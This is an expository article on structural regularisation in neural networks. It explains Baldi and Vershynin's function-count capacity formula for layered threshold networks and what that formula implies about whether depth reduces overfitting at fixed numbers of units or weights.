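# Structural Regularisation and Depth: Do Deep Neural Networks Overfit Less than Shallow Ones of Similar Capacity?

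## Overfitting, capacity and what a fair comparison holds fixed

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, each of which combines the numbers it receives into one number and passes it on. Each connection between units has an adjustable number called a weight, and training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. A shallow network has one layer of units between its input and its output, and a deep network has several, sometimes hundreds. Deep networks often have more weights than there are training examples. Many of them still do well on new cases, although by the usual statistical reasoning they should fit the examples perfectly and do badly on anything new.

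One proposed explanation is that the layered structure itself helps prevent overfitting. Baldi and Vershynin (2019) introduced the phrase "structural regularization" for this idea in *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks*, after proving that, for a given number of units, the networks that can compute the most functions are shallow. They distinguished it from the more familiar suggestion that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, prevents overfitting.

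### A small network

Suppose a botanist wants to recognise one species of iris from four measurements of a flower. A simple network for this has four input units, one for each measurement, six units in a middle or "hidden" layer, and one output unit that gives 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every input unit connects to every hidden unit, and every hidden unit connects to the output. Each connection has one weight, so the network has 4 × 6 = 24 weights into the hidden layer and 6 × 1 = 6 into the output, for a total of 30 weights and 11 units.

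This layout, without the values of the weights, is the network's architecture, written A(4, 6, 1). Its depth, D, is the number of layers of weights, here 2. Its layer count, L, is the number of layers of units, including input and output, here 3, so L = D + 1. A layer's width is its number of units. N is the number of units in the whole network, W the number of weights and n the number of training examples. Each unit outside the input layer also has a bias, an adjustable constant added to its weighted input. W does not include biases, but as Baldi and Vershynin point out, weights and biases together never total more than 2W, and in most networks they total little more than W.

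Two kinds of unit are common in the literature. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted input reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its weighted input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Theorists like threshold units because the functions they compute are easy to count. Practitioners prefer ReLUs because gradient descent needs a nonzero slope, and a threshold unit's slope is zero almost everywhere.

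### Overfitting and what limits it

Training error is the share of training examples that a network gets wrong, and test error is the share of fresh examples from the same source that it gets wrong. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. A network interpolates the data when it fits every training example exactly.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, distinguish two senses of "overfitting". Literally, it means fitting the data, including the noise, more closely than one should expect to. In common use, it also means predicting badly as a result. Their survey keeps to the literal sense because deep networks often fit noise and still predict well. The claim that depth protects against overfitting concerns bad prediction, and the usual measure of that is the generalisation gap. However, a network can have a small gap and still predict badly. For example,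 one that gets 40% of its training examples and 41% of its test examples wrong has a gap of only one percentage point.

Regularisation is anything that keeps the gap small. Explicit regularisation includes weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training). Implicit regularisation is the tendency of the training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) made an early case for it in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. They trained networks with one hidden layer on images of handwritten digits, with no explicit penalty, and found that 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data perfectly. Adding more units could not improve the fit and should have made overfitting worse, but test error kept falling. They guessed that the optimiser leads towards solutions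 of low complexity, perhaps ones with small weights, but admitted that they did not know the right notion of complexity.

Structural regularisation, by contrast, is a limit on overfitting that the architecture imposes whatever the training method. In the simplest case, no setting of the weights reproduces the training labels, so no amount of training can make the network memorise them.

Both effects can appear in a single system. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step and overfit by reproducing their training pictures. Above a certain number of training images, which depends on the model's size, a model cannot memorise them however long it trains. The paper calls this "architectural regularization". With fewer images the model can memorise, but only late in training. A four-million-parameter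 model trained on small greyscale photographs of faces produced good images after about 100,000 steps, however many training images it had. It began to copy training pictures only after roughly 300 steps per training image. With enough images, stopping training between those two points gives a good model that has memorised nothing, although its architecture would have allowed it to. The study varied the width of the models but not their depth, so it has no bearing on the effect of depth.

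### Networks that can fit random labels

A simple experiment sharpened the question of how much the architecture of ordinary networks limits overfitting. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one. A picture of a frog might be labelled "truck", and nothing in the picture could help predict the label. They then trained standard networks on this data without changing the training settings. The results below are for networks without explicit regularisation.

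| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

The networks trained on random labels scored about 10% on new images, no better than guessing. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the real labels. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels for ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in a thousand classes. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of scrambled labels.

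The Inception network therefore had a generalisation gap of about 14 percentage points on the real labels and 90 on the other set, with the same architecture and the same n. The small gap on the real labels was not due to an inability to memorise. Classical learning theory bounds the gap by measuring how rich a class of functions is. If such a bound depends only on the architecture and n, it must hold for both runs, so it has to allow for a 90-point gap and is too loose to be useful for the run with the 14-point gap. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes worst-case bounds for large networks as often vacuous.

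The experiment shows only that these architectures can memorise these quantities of data, and every finite architecture has a limit. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, repeated the test on portions of CIFAR-10, from a sixteenth of the images to all of them, and found that more random labels required wider networks. Language models may be trained on more data than they can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences and estimated that they store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, far too little to memorise all the training text of one such model they cite, which filled about seven terabytes. The puzzle about overfitting concerns networks with more than enough capacity to memorise their training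 data.

For those networks, the experiment does not rule out that an architecture which permits memorisation still favours some functions over others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes "restriction biases", which exclude solutions, from soft biases, which rank solutions without excluding any, and says that an architecture can also induce soft biases. The table above supports this. The Inception network and the larger fully connected network have nearly the same number of parameters and both memorise random labels completely, yet on real labels they finish 33 points apart. The obvious reason is that Inception uses convolution, which applies the same small sets of weights all over the image and so suits photographs. Inception is also deeper, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of depth. Bartlett and colleagues note that none of the results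 in their long survey gives a reason to think that depth improves generalisation.

A preference of this kind helps little unless the labels have a pattern. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on each version of the data. The networks largely agreed about new images when the labels were real, but when the labels were random they agreed only on the training images and made conflicting, confident predictions on all others.

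None of this settles whether the preference comes from the architecture or from the training. Neyshabur and colleagues believed that the vast majority of perfect fits in a large network would overfit badly, in which case the optimiser must be selecting the good ones. Wilson argues instead that good fits take up far more of the space of possible weights than bad ones, so almost any search would find them. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) tests this by drawing weights at random until they fit the data, without any training, and comparing the resulting networks with trained ones.

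### Two measures of capacity

Matching capacity across architectures requires a definition of capacity. Function-count capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions that an architecture can compute on a finite set of inputs. For example, a single threshold unit with two binary inputs can receive four combinations of inputs, and there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign yes or no to them. The unit can produce 14 of the 16. The exceptions are "exactly one input is 1" and its negation, because no straight line separates the two corners of a square where exactly one input is 1 from the other two. The function-count capacity is therefore log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits. Baldi and Vershynin, who also derive a formula for whole layered networks, interpret this number as an upper limit on how much information training can store in the architecture.

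The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible yes/no way. The class needs to do this for only one set of that size. If the same threshold unit can take any real numbers as inputs, it can label three points in all eight ways, provided they do not lie on a line. It cannot label any four points in all sixteen ways, so its VC dimension is 3.

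The function count is the number of different functions an architecture can compute on a chosen finite set of inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the architecture can label in every possible way, and it also applies when inputs are continuous. The two are related, because an architecture that can label d inputs in every possible way can compute 2ᵈ functions on them, but they need not rank two architectures in the same order.

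### What "similar capacity" can mean

The simplest budget is the number of units. Baldi and Vershynin give a loosely biological reason for using it, which is that a brain may keep about the same number of neurons while the connections among them change. Networks with the same number of units can still differ in size by other measures. The iris network shows this when its hidden units are placed either in one layer or in two equal layers, with the four inputs and the single output unchanged.

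| Hidden units | One hidden layer | Weights | Two hidden layers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A(4, 6, 1) | 30 | A(4, 3, 3, 1) | 24 |
| 10 | A(4, 10, 1) | 50 | A(4, 5, 5, 1) | 50 |
| 20 | A(4, 20, 1) | 100 | A(4, 10, 10, 1) | 150 |

Splitting the hidden layer into two equal layers halves the connections to the input and to the output, but adds connections between the two new layers, and their number grows with the square of the width. The split therefore reduces the total number of weights when there are few hidden units and increases it when there are many. If a deep network overfits less than a shallow one with the same number of hidden units N, it may simply have fewer weights, so one has to compare the weight counts too.

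A budget of weights is closer to what engineers mean by size, since W largely determines memory and computation. It also seems to track memorisation fairly well, at least in transformers. Morris and colleagues found that a one-layer model with 469,000 parameters stored 3.65 bits per parameter, while a model with eight narrower layers and 535,000 parameters stored 3.83. The number of bits per parameter is not universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 for its small transformers, though there too the total grew roughly in line with the parameter count. These are measurements of what the models stored after training, which may be less than their architectures could hold.

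Matching VC dimension would be the natural choice for testing the classical theory, but theorists have only bounds on it for large networks, so it is hard to use as a budget. Experimenters can more easily match training fit by comparing only networks that interpolate the same data, so that training error is zero and the generalisation gap equals the test error. However, two networks can both interpolate the data while one has much more spare capacity, as Neyshabur and colleagues' networks did with more than 32 units. Under any of these budgets, the training set size n must also stay the same, because more data usually narrows the gap by itself.

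Adding a layer while keeping the width constant also adds weights, equal in number to the square of the width. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) gives the total for such networks as growing with the number of layers times the width squared. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, going from one hidden layer of 512 units to three added 525,312 parameters, an increase of 43%, and test accuracy on real labels rose by about two points. Either the depth or the extra parameters may have produced the gain. *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?* (2026) changes width as well as depth, comparing a network with one hidden layer of 120 units to one with layers of 500, 300 and 60, which has 5.9 times as many parameters. Such tests can help an engineer decide whether to build the bigger network, but they cannot show whether depth reduces overfitting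 at a given capacity, because the capacity changes too.

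## Counting the functions a layered network can compute

The case for structural regularisation rests on a formula for function-count capacity that Baldi and Vershynin proved in 2019. It applies to layered networks of threshold units with binary inputs, in which every unit connects to all units of the next layer and to no others. Up to a constant factor, the capacity of such a network is a sum with one term for each layer of weights, derived by counting the functions that individual units can compute.

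### One threshold unit

A unit with n₁ binary inputs can receive 2^n₁ input patterns, and there are 2^(2^n₁) functions that assign yes or no to each pattern. With ten inputs there are 1,024 patterns, so it takes 1,024 bits to specify one of these functions. A threshold unit can compute only about 2^(n₁²) of them, a tiny share. Its capacity is therefore about n₁² bits, which is at most 100 bits with ten inputs.

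The upper limit comes from treating each setting of the unit's n₁ weights and bias as a point in a space of n₁ + 1 dimensions. Each input pattern divides this space with a hyperplane, a flat surface through the origin. The unit outputs 1 for that pattern if its setting lies on one side of the hyperplane and 0 if it lies on the other. Together the hyperplanes cut the space into regions, and two settings compute the same function exactly when they lie in the same region. By a classical theorem, p hyperplanes through the origin of a d-dimensional space create at most twice the sum of the binomial coefficients (p − 1 choose k), for k from 0 to d − 1. With two inputs there are four hyperplanes in three dimensions, so the limit is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which is exactly the number of functions such a unit can compute. With more inputs the limit is at most 2^(n₁²).

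A simple argument gives a lower bound of about half the capacity. The input patterns are the corners of a cube, which splits into two opposite faces. Given any threshold function on one face, changing the weight of the input that differs between the faces moves the dividing surface across the other face without changing the function on the first. As the surface passes the other face's corners one at a time, it produces 2^(n₁ − 1) + 1 different functions. Going from n₁ − 1 inputs to n₁ therefore adds at least n₁ − 1 bits, so the total is at least n₁(n₁ − 1)/2. Zuev proved in 1989 that the capacity is n₁² to leading order.

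In *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, Xie (2026) shows that the capacity of a threshold neuron with n₁ inputs is n₁² − log₂(n₁!) + 1 bits, with an error that vanishes rapidly as n₁ grows. For 100 inputs, this is about 9,476 bits. To prove this, Xie picks n₁ input patterns at random and considers the line where their hyperplanes meet. Almost always, no other pattern's hyperplane contains that line, so nearly every choice of n₁ patterns has its own line. The number of these lines gives a lower limit on the number of regions that almost matches the upper limit. Xie links to a conversation in which ChatGPT proved a weaker version of the theorem.

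The figure n₁² also has an intuitive explanation, from *Neuronal Capacity* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2018). About n₁ examples, those closest to the dividing surface, are enough to determine the function, and each example has n₁ bits.

### Adding layers

Suppose n₂ units all receive the same n₁ inputs. Each unit's weights can vary independently of the others', so the numbers of functions the units can compute multiply, which means their capacities in bits add. If all the outputs are visible, the layer's capacity is n₂ times that of one unit, or about n₁² × n₂ bits.

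A narrow layer can limit the capacity of every unit above it. Suppose a unit receives its inputs from the nₖ units of layer k, and some earlier layer has only p units. The earlier layer can produce at most 2^p different codes, and everything after it depends only on the code, however wide the later layers are. The unit's weight space therefore contains at most 2^p different hyperplanes, and the region count gives at most (2^p)^nₖ functions, or p × nₖ bits. If all 2^nₖ input patterns could occur, the capacity would be about nₖ² bits. For example, a unit with 1,000 inputs that all depend on an earlier layer of 250 units has a capacity of at most 250,000 bits instead of a million.

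The upper bound for the whole network follows in three steps.

1. Each unit in layer 2 has at most n₁ × n₁ bits, so layer 2 as a whole has at most n₁ × n₁ × n₂.
2. For any fixed weights up to layer k, at most 2^min(n₁, …, nₖ) codes reach layer k + 1. Each of its nₖ₊₁ units then has at most min(n₁, …, nₖ) × nₖ bits.
3. The number of functions that the network can compute is at most the product of the numbers of choices at successive layers, so the bits add up.

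The result is the sum in Baldi and Vershynin's theorem:

**S = Σ min(n₁, …, nₖ) × nₖ × nₖ₊₁, for k from 1 to L − 1**

The theorem bounds the capacity C by c × S ≤ C ≤ S, where c is a positive constant independent of the number and sizes of the layers. The upper bound requires at least four units in every layer except the output. The lower bound requires nⱼ > 18 log₂(L × nₖ) for every pair of layers j < k, which stops layers from growing too fast.

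There are nₖ × nₖ₊₁ weights between two neighbouring layers, so each weight contributes as many bits to the formula as there are units in the smallest layer up to that point. The table applies the formula to the architecture A(1000, 250, 1000, 1000, 1), which meets the condition.

| Weights between | Number of weights | Bits per weight | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | 250,000 | 1,000 | 250,000,000 |
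| Layers 2 and 3 | 250,000 | 250 | 62,500,000 |
| Layers 3 and 4 | 1,000,000 | 250 | 250,000,000 |
| Layers 4 and 5 | 1,000 | 250 | 250,000 |
| Whole network | 1,501,000 | 375 on average | 562,750,000 |

The million weights between layers 3 and 4 connect two wide layers, but each contributes only 250 bits because the narrow second layer is a bottleneck.

The condition on layer sizes is needed because a network with one output has a capacity of at most 2^n₁ bits, which it would reach if it could compute every yes/no function of its inputs. With 10 inputs and a hidden layer of a million units, the formula would give 110 million bits, but the maximum is 1,024. The iris network A(4, 6, 1) also fails the condition: if its four measurements were binary, the formula would give 120 bits, although the maximum would be 16. Baldi and Vershynin show that some such condition is unavoidable and that theirs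 is close to the weakest possible. The formula therefore applies to fairly large networks whose layers do not grow explosively from one to the next.

An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, is a useful test case. With one hidden layer, its architecture is A(n₁, n₂, n₁) and it has W = 2n₁n₂ weights. The weights into the hidden layer contribute n₁²n₂ bits, and the weights out of it contribute min(n₁, n₂) × n₁n₂ bits.

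In an expansive autoencoder, whose hidden layer is wider than its input, the weights into and out of the hidden layer contribute equally, and the total is 2n₁²n₂ bits, or n₁ bits per weight. With 1,000 inputs and 2,000 hidden units, that makes 4 billion bits for 4 million weights. In a compressive autoencoder, whose hidden layer is narrower than its input, each outgoing weight contributes only n₂ bits, and the total is n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂). With 1,000 inputs and 500 hidden units, that makes 750 million bits for 1 million weights. Most of the difference between the two networks comes from the number of weights. The bottleneck also lowers the average from 1,000 bits per weight to 750, but the average in a compressive autoencoder with one hidden layer can never fall below n₁/2.

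### Why different weights still give different functions

The upper bound counts the choices available at each layer, but different choices can produce the same overall function. For example, the function stays the same if two hidden units are swapped along with their connections, or if a hidden unit to which the output unit gives zero weight computes something different. Such duplicates could in principle make the true capacity much smaller than the formula gives. To rule this out, Baldi and Vershynin construct a large family of networks that provably compute different functions, using techniques they call multiplexing, enrichment and stacking.

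Multiplexing deals with a single hidden layer. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and 1,024 hidden units feeding one output unit. Ten of the inputs serve as a selector, which has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, one for each hidden unit. Each hidden unit's weights make it compute some threshold function of the other 990 inputs when the selector is set to that unit's number, and output 0 otherwise. This is possible because large enough weights on the selector inputs can force a threshold unit's output to 0 whenever the setting is wrong. The output unit computes "or", so it outputs 1 if any hidden unit does. With the selector set to 37, the network therefore computes hidden unit 37's function.

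Running through all the selector settings reveals each hidden unit's function in turn, so two such networks compute different functions if even one hidden unit's function differs. The capacity is therefore at least 1,024 times that of a unit with 990 inputs, and setting aside ten inputs as selectors reduces it by only about 2%. With one hidden layer, the capacity is n₁²n₂ to leading order, provided that log₂ n₂ is small compared with n₁, so having a single output unit barely reduces the capacity.

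When the first hidden layer is wider than the input, the capacity of a unit in the second hidden layer depends on how the binary codes it receives are arranged. With 1,000 inputs and a first hidden layer of 4,000 units, for example, a second-layer unit has 4,000 inputs but receives at most 2^1,000 different codes. Some arrangements of points in general allow very little capacity. If the points all lie on one line, a threshold unit can do little more than cut the line at one place. Baldi and Vershynin prove that binary codes are never this restrictive, and that any set of M binary codes gives a threshold unit a capacity of more than (log₂ M)²/16 bits. For 2^1,000 codes this guarantees 62,500 bits, still far below the upper limit of 1,000 × 4,000 = 4 million.

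Enrichment improves on this by choosing the weights of the first hidden layer so that the codes are well spread out. In the example, it divides the 1,000 inputs into 250 blocks of four. Each block has 16 possible patterns, and the first hidden layer has one unit for each pattern, which makes 250 × 16 = 4,000 units. A unit in the next layer can attach a separate weight to each of the 16 patterns, whereas with the original inputs it could only add up four weights per block. The unit's capacity is at least 500,000 bits, an eighth of the upper limit. Multiplexing in the second hidden layer then carries this variety through to the output.

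For deeper networks, using only the layers that contribute most and passing signals through the others gives only the largest term of the sum, which may be smaller than the sum by a factor of about L. Stacking recovers the other terms by fitting many small networks, each with two hidden layers, into the large one, each starting one layer above the last. Extra selector inputs determine which small network controls the final output. The small networks can compute their functions independently, so their capacities add.

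To make room for the small networks and the signals passing between them, the proof uses layers up to six times as wide as those in the sum. Scaling the widths back down reduces the lower bound by a factor of 6³ = 216. Baldi and Vershynin do not work out the constant c, and they leave open whether the capacity of deep networks approaches the full sum as the layers grow. The theorem alone therefore does not establish that one deep network can compute more functions than another, even when the formula gives it twice as many bits.

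### Capacity as a limit on storage

Training selects one of the 2^C functions that an architecture can compute, and specifying that function takes C bits. Baldi and Vershynin therefore treat C as a limit on storage. On average, each of the W weights can store at most C/W bits.

A real-valued weight has endlessly many digits, but most of them have no effect on what the network does. For example, a unit with two binary inputs, both weighted 1, and a threshold of 1.5 outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Changing one weight to 1.01 leaves every output the same. This unit can store at most 3.8 bits, however precise its weights are.

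Low precision reduces capacity. If every weight must be +1 or −1, the capacity of a unit with n₁ inputs falls from about n₁² bits to about n₁. In wide layers, even ordinary 32-bit numbers can limit storage well before the architecture does. By Xie's formula, a unit with 1,000 inputs has a capacity of about 991,000 bits, but its 1,001 parameters take up only 32,032 bits at 32 bits each. The capacity that Morris and colleagues measured in language models is lower still, at 3.6 bits per parameter.

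The storage reading also implies a minimum number of errors, which is a simple form of structural regularisation. If the shortest complete description of a target function takes D bits, and D is larger than C, then no setting of the weights computes the target exactly. One could describe the target by giving the network's best approximation, in C bits, and then listing the inputs on which it is wrong, at n₁ bits each. That description must take at least D bits, so the network makes at least about (D − C)/n₁ errors over all possible inputs.

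Memorisation depends only on how many different functions the network can compute on the training examples. The upper bound adapts easily to this count, even when the inputs are real numbers. With n training examples, at most n different codes can reach any layer, so each weight contributes at most log₂ n bits and the whole network at most W log₂ n. Memorising arbitrary yes/no labels takes n bits, so a threshold network cannot memorise every labelling once n exceeds W log₂ n, whatever its depth.

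For networks of ordinary size, this limit is far above what memorising the training labels would require. The smallest network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had about 1.2 million parameters and was trained on 50,000 images. For a threshold network of that size, W log₂ n is about 19 million bits, more than a hundred times the roughly 166,000 bits needed to specify a random choice among ten labels for every image.

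Function-count capacity can also be much larger than the VC dimension, the number of labels a network can memorise. According to *A theory of capacity and sparse neural encoding* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2021), the capacity for yes/no functions of n₁ binary inputs can be up to about n₁ times the VC dimension. A single threshold unit comes close to this limit, with a capacity of about n₁² bits and a VC dimension of n₁ + 1.

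The same paper's main result is that the number of examples a threshold unit can fit depends heavily on the labels. If half the labels are 1, chosen at random, the unit can fit roughly as many examples as it has inputs. If only a small fraction q of the labels are 1, it can fit many more, because a flat surface can easily separate a few points from the rest. For large numbers of normally distributed random inputs, the unit can almost certainly fit all n examples if 2nq ln(n/n₁) is less than n₁, and almost certainly cannot if it is greater.

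A unit with 1,000 inputs, for instance, can fit about 10,000 examples if no more than 2.2% of them have the label 1. Labels that are nearly all 0 are highly predictable, so all 10,000 together carry only about 1,500 bits of information. Under somewhat stricter conditions, a very simple learning rule can find suitable weights by adding up the input vectors of the examples labelled 1.

### Other units and other connections

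The table gives the leading-order capacities of single units with n₁ binary inputs, and of one kind of layer. Most come from Baldi and Vershynin's 2018 paper.

| Unit or layer | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|
| Threshold unit | n₁² |
| Threshold unit with positive weights only | n₁² |
| Threshold unit with weights of +1 or −1 | n₁ |
| Polynomial threshold unit of degree d | n₁^(d + 1)/d! |
| ReLU unit followed by a threshold | n₁² |
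| Threshold unit multiplied by another threshold unit | 2n₁² |
| Convolutional layer with one s × s filter | s⁴ |

Requiring positive weights makes little difference. The weights can have 2^n₁ sign patterns and, without a bias, each allows equally many functions by symmetry. Fixing the signs therefore removes only n₁ of about n₁² bits. When Baldi and Vershynin listed their open questions in 2019, nobody had extended the results for positive or ±1 weights to networks with several layers.

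A polynomial threshold unit applies its threshold to a polynomial in the inputs instead of a weighted sum. A unit of degree 2 also has a weight for each product of two inputs. With 100 inputs, its capacity is about 500,000 bits, compared with about 10,000 for an ordinary unit. It has about 50 times as many weights, so its capacity per weight is still about n₁ bits. For one hidden layer of such units, Baldi and Vershynin proved that the capacity is n₂ times that of a single unit, as long as the hidden layer is not too wide. They left the case of several hidden layers open.

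The count changes far more when units share weights, as in a convolutional layer, where all units use the same small filter. A 5 × 5 filter has 25 inputs, so the whole layer has a capacity of about 25² = 625 bits, however many units it contains. A fully connected layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs has a capacity of about a billion bits. Baldi and Vershynin expect their methods to carry over to whole convolutional networks but give no formula for such networks.

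Adding connections has the opposite effect. If all N units of a network connect to one another, so that signals can circulate, its capacity is about N³ bits. Here two networks count as the same only if they pass through the same sequence of states from every starting point.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, rely on attention, in which some units' outputs multiply other units' outputs or weights. In *The Quarks of Attention*, Baldi and Vershynin study the simplest case, where the output of one threshold unit multiplies that of another with the same n₁ inputs. The pair has a capacity of 2n₁² bits. This is the maximum for two such units, because a network's capacity never exceeds the sum of its units' capacities. A hidden layer of n₂ such pairs followed by an output unit has a capacity of 2n₁²n₂ bits, and the proof again uses multiplexing.

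For an actual transformer layer, they offer only a rough estimate. Attention compares a query vector and a key vector at each position in the text. If there are t positions and each vector consists of v binary numbers, the queries and keys have at most 2^(2tv) possible settings, which take 2tv bits to specify. This estimate leaves out the rest of the transformer and counts the states of the attention mechanism instead of the functions the network can compute.

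The most important gap concerns ReLU units, which most practical networks use. Baldi and Vershynin treated a single ReLU unit followed by a threshold and concluded that its capacity is n₁² to leading order. They also counted n₁ − 1 additional bits for the ReLU, because the final threshold can shift the dividing surface. But an ordinary threshold unit can already compute the functions that these shifted surfaces define, so the two units should have equal capacity, which leaves the leading term unchanged.

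They conjectured that networks with several layers of ReLU units have essentially the same capacity as those with threshold units. Their proof of the upper bound does not extend to ReLU networks, because it relies on a layer of p units producing at most 2^p codes. A single ReLU unit with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on outputs a different number for every binary input, so even a very narrow ReLU layer can preserve all the information in that input.

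Depth may also matter more in ReLU networks than the threshold formula suggests. When all layers have the same width, that formula grows linearly with the number of layers of weights. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) gives an upper bound on memorisation by ReLU networks that involves the square of the depth, although the actual capacity may grow more slowly. Baldi and Vershynin pointed out that the VC dimension of ReLU networks can grow faster than linearly with depth, but they left open whether the function count does too.

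## What the count says about depth, and the argument for structural regularisation

Baldi and Vershynin used their formula to find which architectures can compute the most and the fewest functions, given either a fixed number of units or a fixed number of weights. Their results are for fully connected networks of threshold units with binary inputs.

### A fixed number of units

If N units form L layers of equal width, each of the L − 1 terms in the formula is (N/L)³. The capacity is therefore about N³/L², which for fixed N falls quickly as L grows. For example, 12,000 units have a capacity of 128 billion bits in three layers of 4,000, but only 11 billion in twelve layers of 1,000.

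These two networks differ in more than depth. The number of weights falls from 32 million to 11 million, and because the input counts as a layer, the number of inputs falls from 4,000 to 1,000. Each weight contributes as many bits as a layer has units, so its contribution falls from 4,000 bits to 1,000. Capacity falls by a factor of 2.9 because there are fewer weights and by a further factor of 4 because each weight contributes less, which together account for the whole difference. The networks take different numbers of inputs, so nobody could train both on the same data.

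If the size of the input layer can vary, A(2N/3, N/3) has the largest capacity. To show this, Baldi and Vershynin move every unit above the second layer into the input layer. For three layers of n, m and p units, the move raises the capacity given by the formula from at most (n² + np)m bits to (n + p)²m bits. With two layers left, the capacity is n²m, which is largest when the input layer has two thirds of the units. The maximum is 4N³/27 bits (the paper prints 4N³/9, a slip that does not affect the argument). Adding a single output unit barely changes this, so the network with the largest capacity for yes/no questions has one hidden layer, half as wide as its input.

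For a fixed number of inputs and a fixed budget of either units or weights, the deepest possible architecture, a chain with one unit in every hidden layer, has the smallest capacity. The first hidden unit outputs only one bit, and later units can only pass it on, flip it or replace it with a constant. A chain with 1,000 inputs therefore computes exactly the same functions as a single threshold unit, whatever its length, and has a capacity of about 991,000 bits. A first hidden layer with one unit imposes the same limit even when later layers are wide. The architecture A(1000, 1, 1000, 1000, 1) has over a million weights and two wide hidden layers, but it too computes only what a single threshold unit can.

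In practice the data determine the number of inputs. When Baldi and Vershynin fix n₁ as well as N, the best architecture is deeper if the inputs make up less than half of the units. The formula is then largest for A(n₁, N/2, N/2 − n₁), which has two hidden layers once an output unit is added. One hidden layer is best only if the inputs make up at least half. The table shows the formula's values for 1,000 inputs, 5,000 hidden units and one output.

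| Hidden layers | Weights | Capacity by the formula (billion bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One of 5,000 | 5,005,000 | 5.01 |
| One of 3,000, then one of 2,000 | 9,002,000 | 9.00 |
| Five of 1,000 | 5,001,000 | 5.00 |
| Ten of 500 | 2,750,500 | 1.63 |
| Fifty of 100 | 590,100 | 0.15 |

In the first three rows no hidden layer is narrower than the input, so each weight contributes 1,000 bits and the capacity is proportional to the number of weights. In the last two rows the layers are narrower, which reduces both the number of weights and the contribution of most of them.

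The theorem's lower bound contains an unknown constant, so these figures do not settle every comparison. The networks with ten and fifty hidden layers compute fewer functions than the one with a single hidden layer. The advantage of two hidden layers over one is proven only for networks much larger than these, because in the formula it grows in proportion to N/n₁ and eventually exceeds any constant.

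Depth can also help a network with few inputs to memorise. A network with n₁ inputs and one hidden layer of m units can memorise yes/no labels for about n₁ × m examples in general position, since each hidden unit can handle its own batch of n₁ examples. In 1988 Eric Baum asked whether a deeper network could memorise K examples with only about √K hidden units. For a million examples with 100 inputs each, that would mean about 1,000 units instead of 10,000. In *Memory capacity of neural networks with threshold and ReLU activations*, Vershynin (2020) showed that a deeper network can do this, up to logarithmic factors, if the network is large and the examples are not too close together.

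### A fixed number of weights

The input is one of the layers that limit a weight's contribution, so no weight contributes more than n₁ bits, and the capacity is at most n₁W. A network of any depth reaches this value, up to the unknown constant, if all its hidden layers are at least as wide as its input.

The following networks all have one output and about 2 million weights.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Weights | Capacity by the formula (billion bits) |
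|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One of 2,000 | 2,002,000 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | Two of 1,000 | 2,001,000 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | One of 500, then one of 3,000 | 2,003,000 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | Seven of 500 | 2,000,500 | 1.25 |
| 500 | One of 4,000 | 2,004,000 | 1.00 |
| 500 | Eight of 500 | 2,000,500 | 1.00 |

With 1,000 inputs, seven hidden layers of 500 units lose more than a third of the capacity. A network with only two hidden layers loses just as much if the first has 500 units. With 500 inputs, eight hidden layers of 500 units have as much capacity as a single wide one, because no layer is narrower than the input. In the formula, the loss comes from narrow layers, and depth has no effect of its own.

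Depth makes narrow layers hard to avoid when the number of weights is fixed. With 1,000 inputs, each hidden layer of 1,000 units takes a million weights, so a network with 2 million weights can have only two such layers. Adding more layers requires making some of them narrower. A network with 191 hidden layers of 100 units also has 2 million weights, and its capacity is at most 0.29 billion bits.

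The comparison between one hidden layer of 2,000 units and seven of 500 does not depend on the unknown constant. The constant affects only the lower bound, so the upper bound of 1.25 billion bits on the deep network's capacity still holds. For the shallow network, multiplexing gives a lower bound that does not involve the constant. Using 11 of the 1,000 inputs as selectors leaves 989, and the network's capacity is at least 2,000 times that of a single unit with 989 inputs. By Xie's formula, such a unit has a capacity of about 969,700 bits, so the network's capacity is at least about 1.94 billion bits. The shallow network can therefore compute at least 2 to the power of 690 million times as many functions as the deep one.

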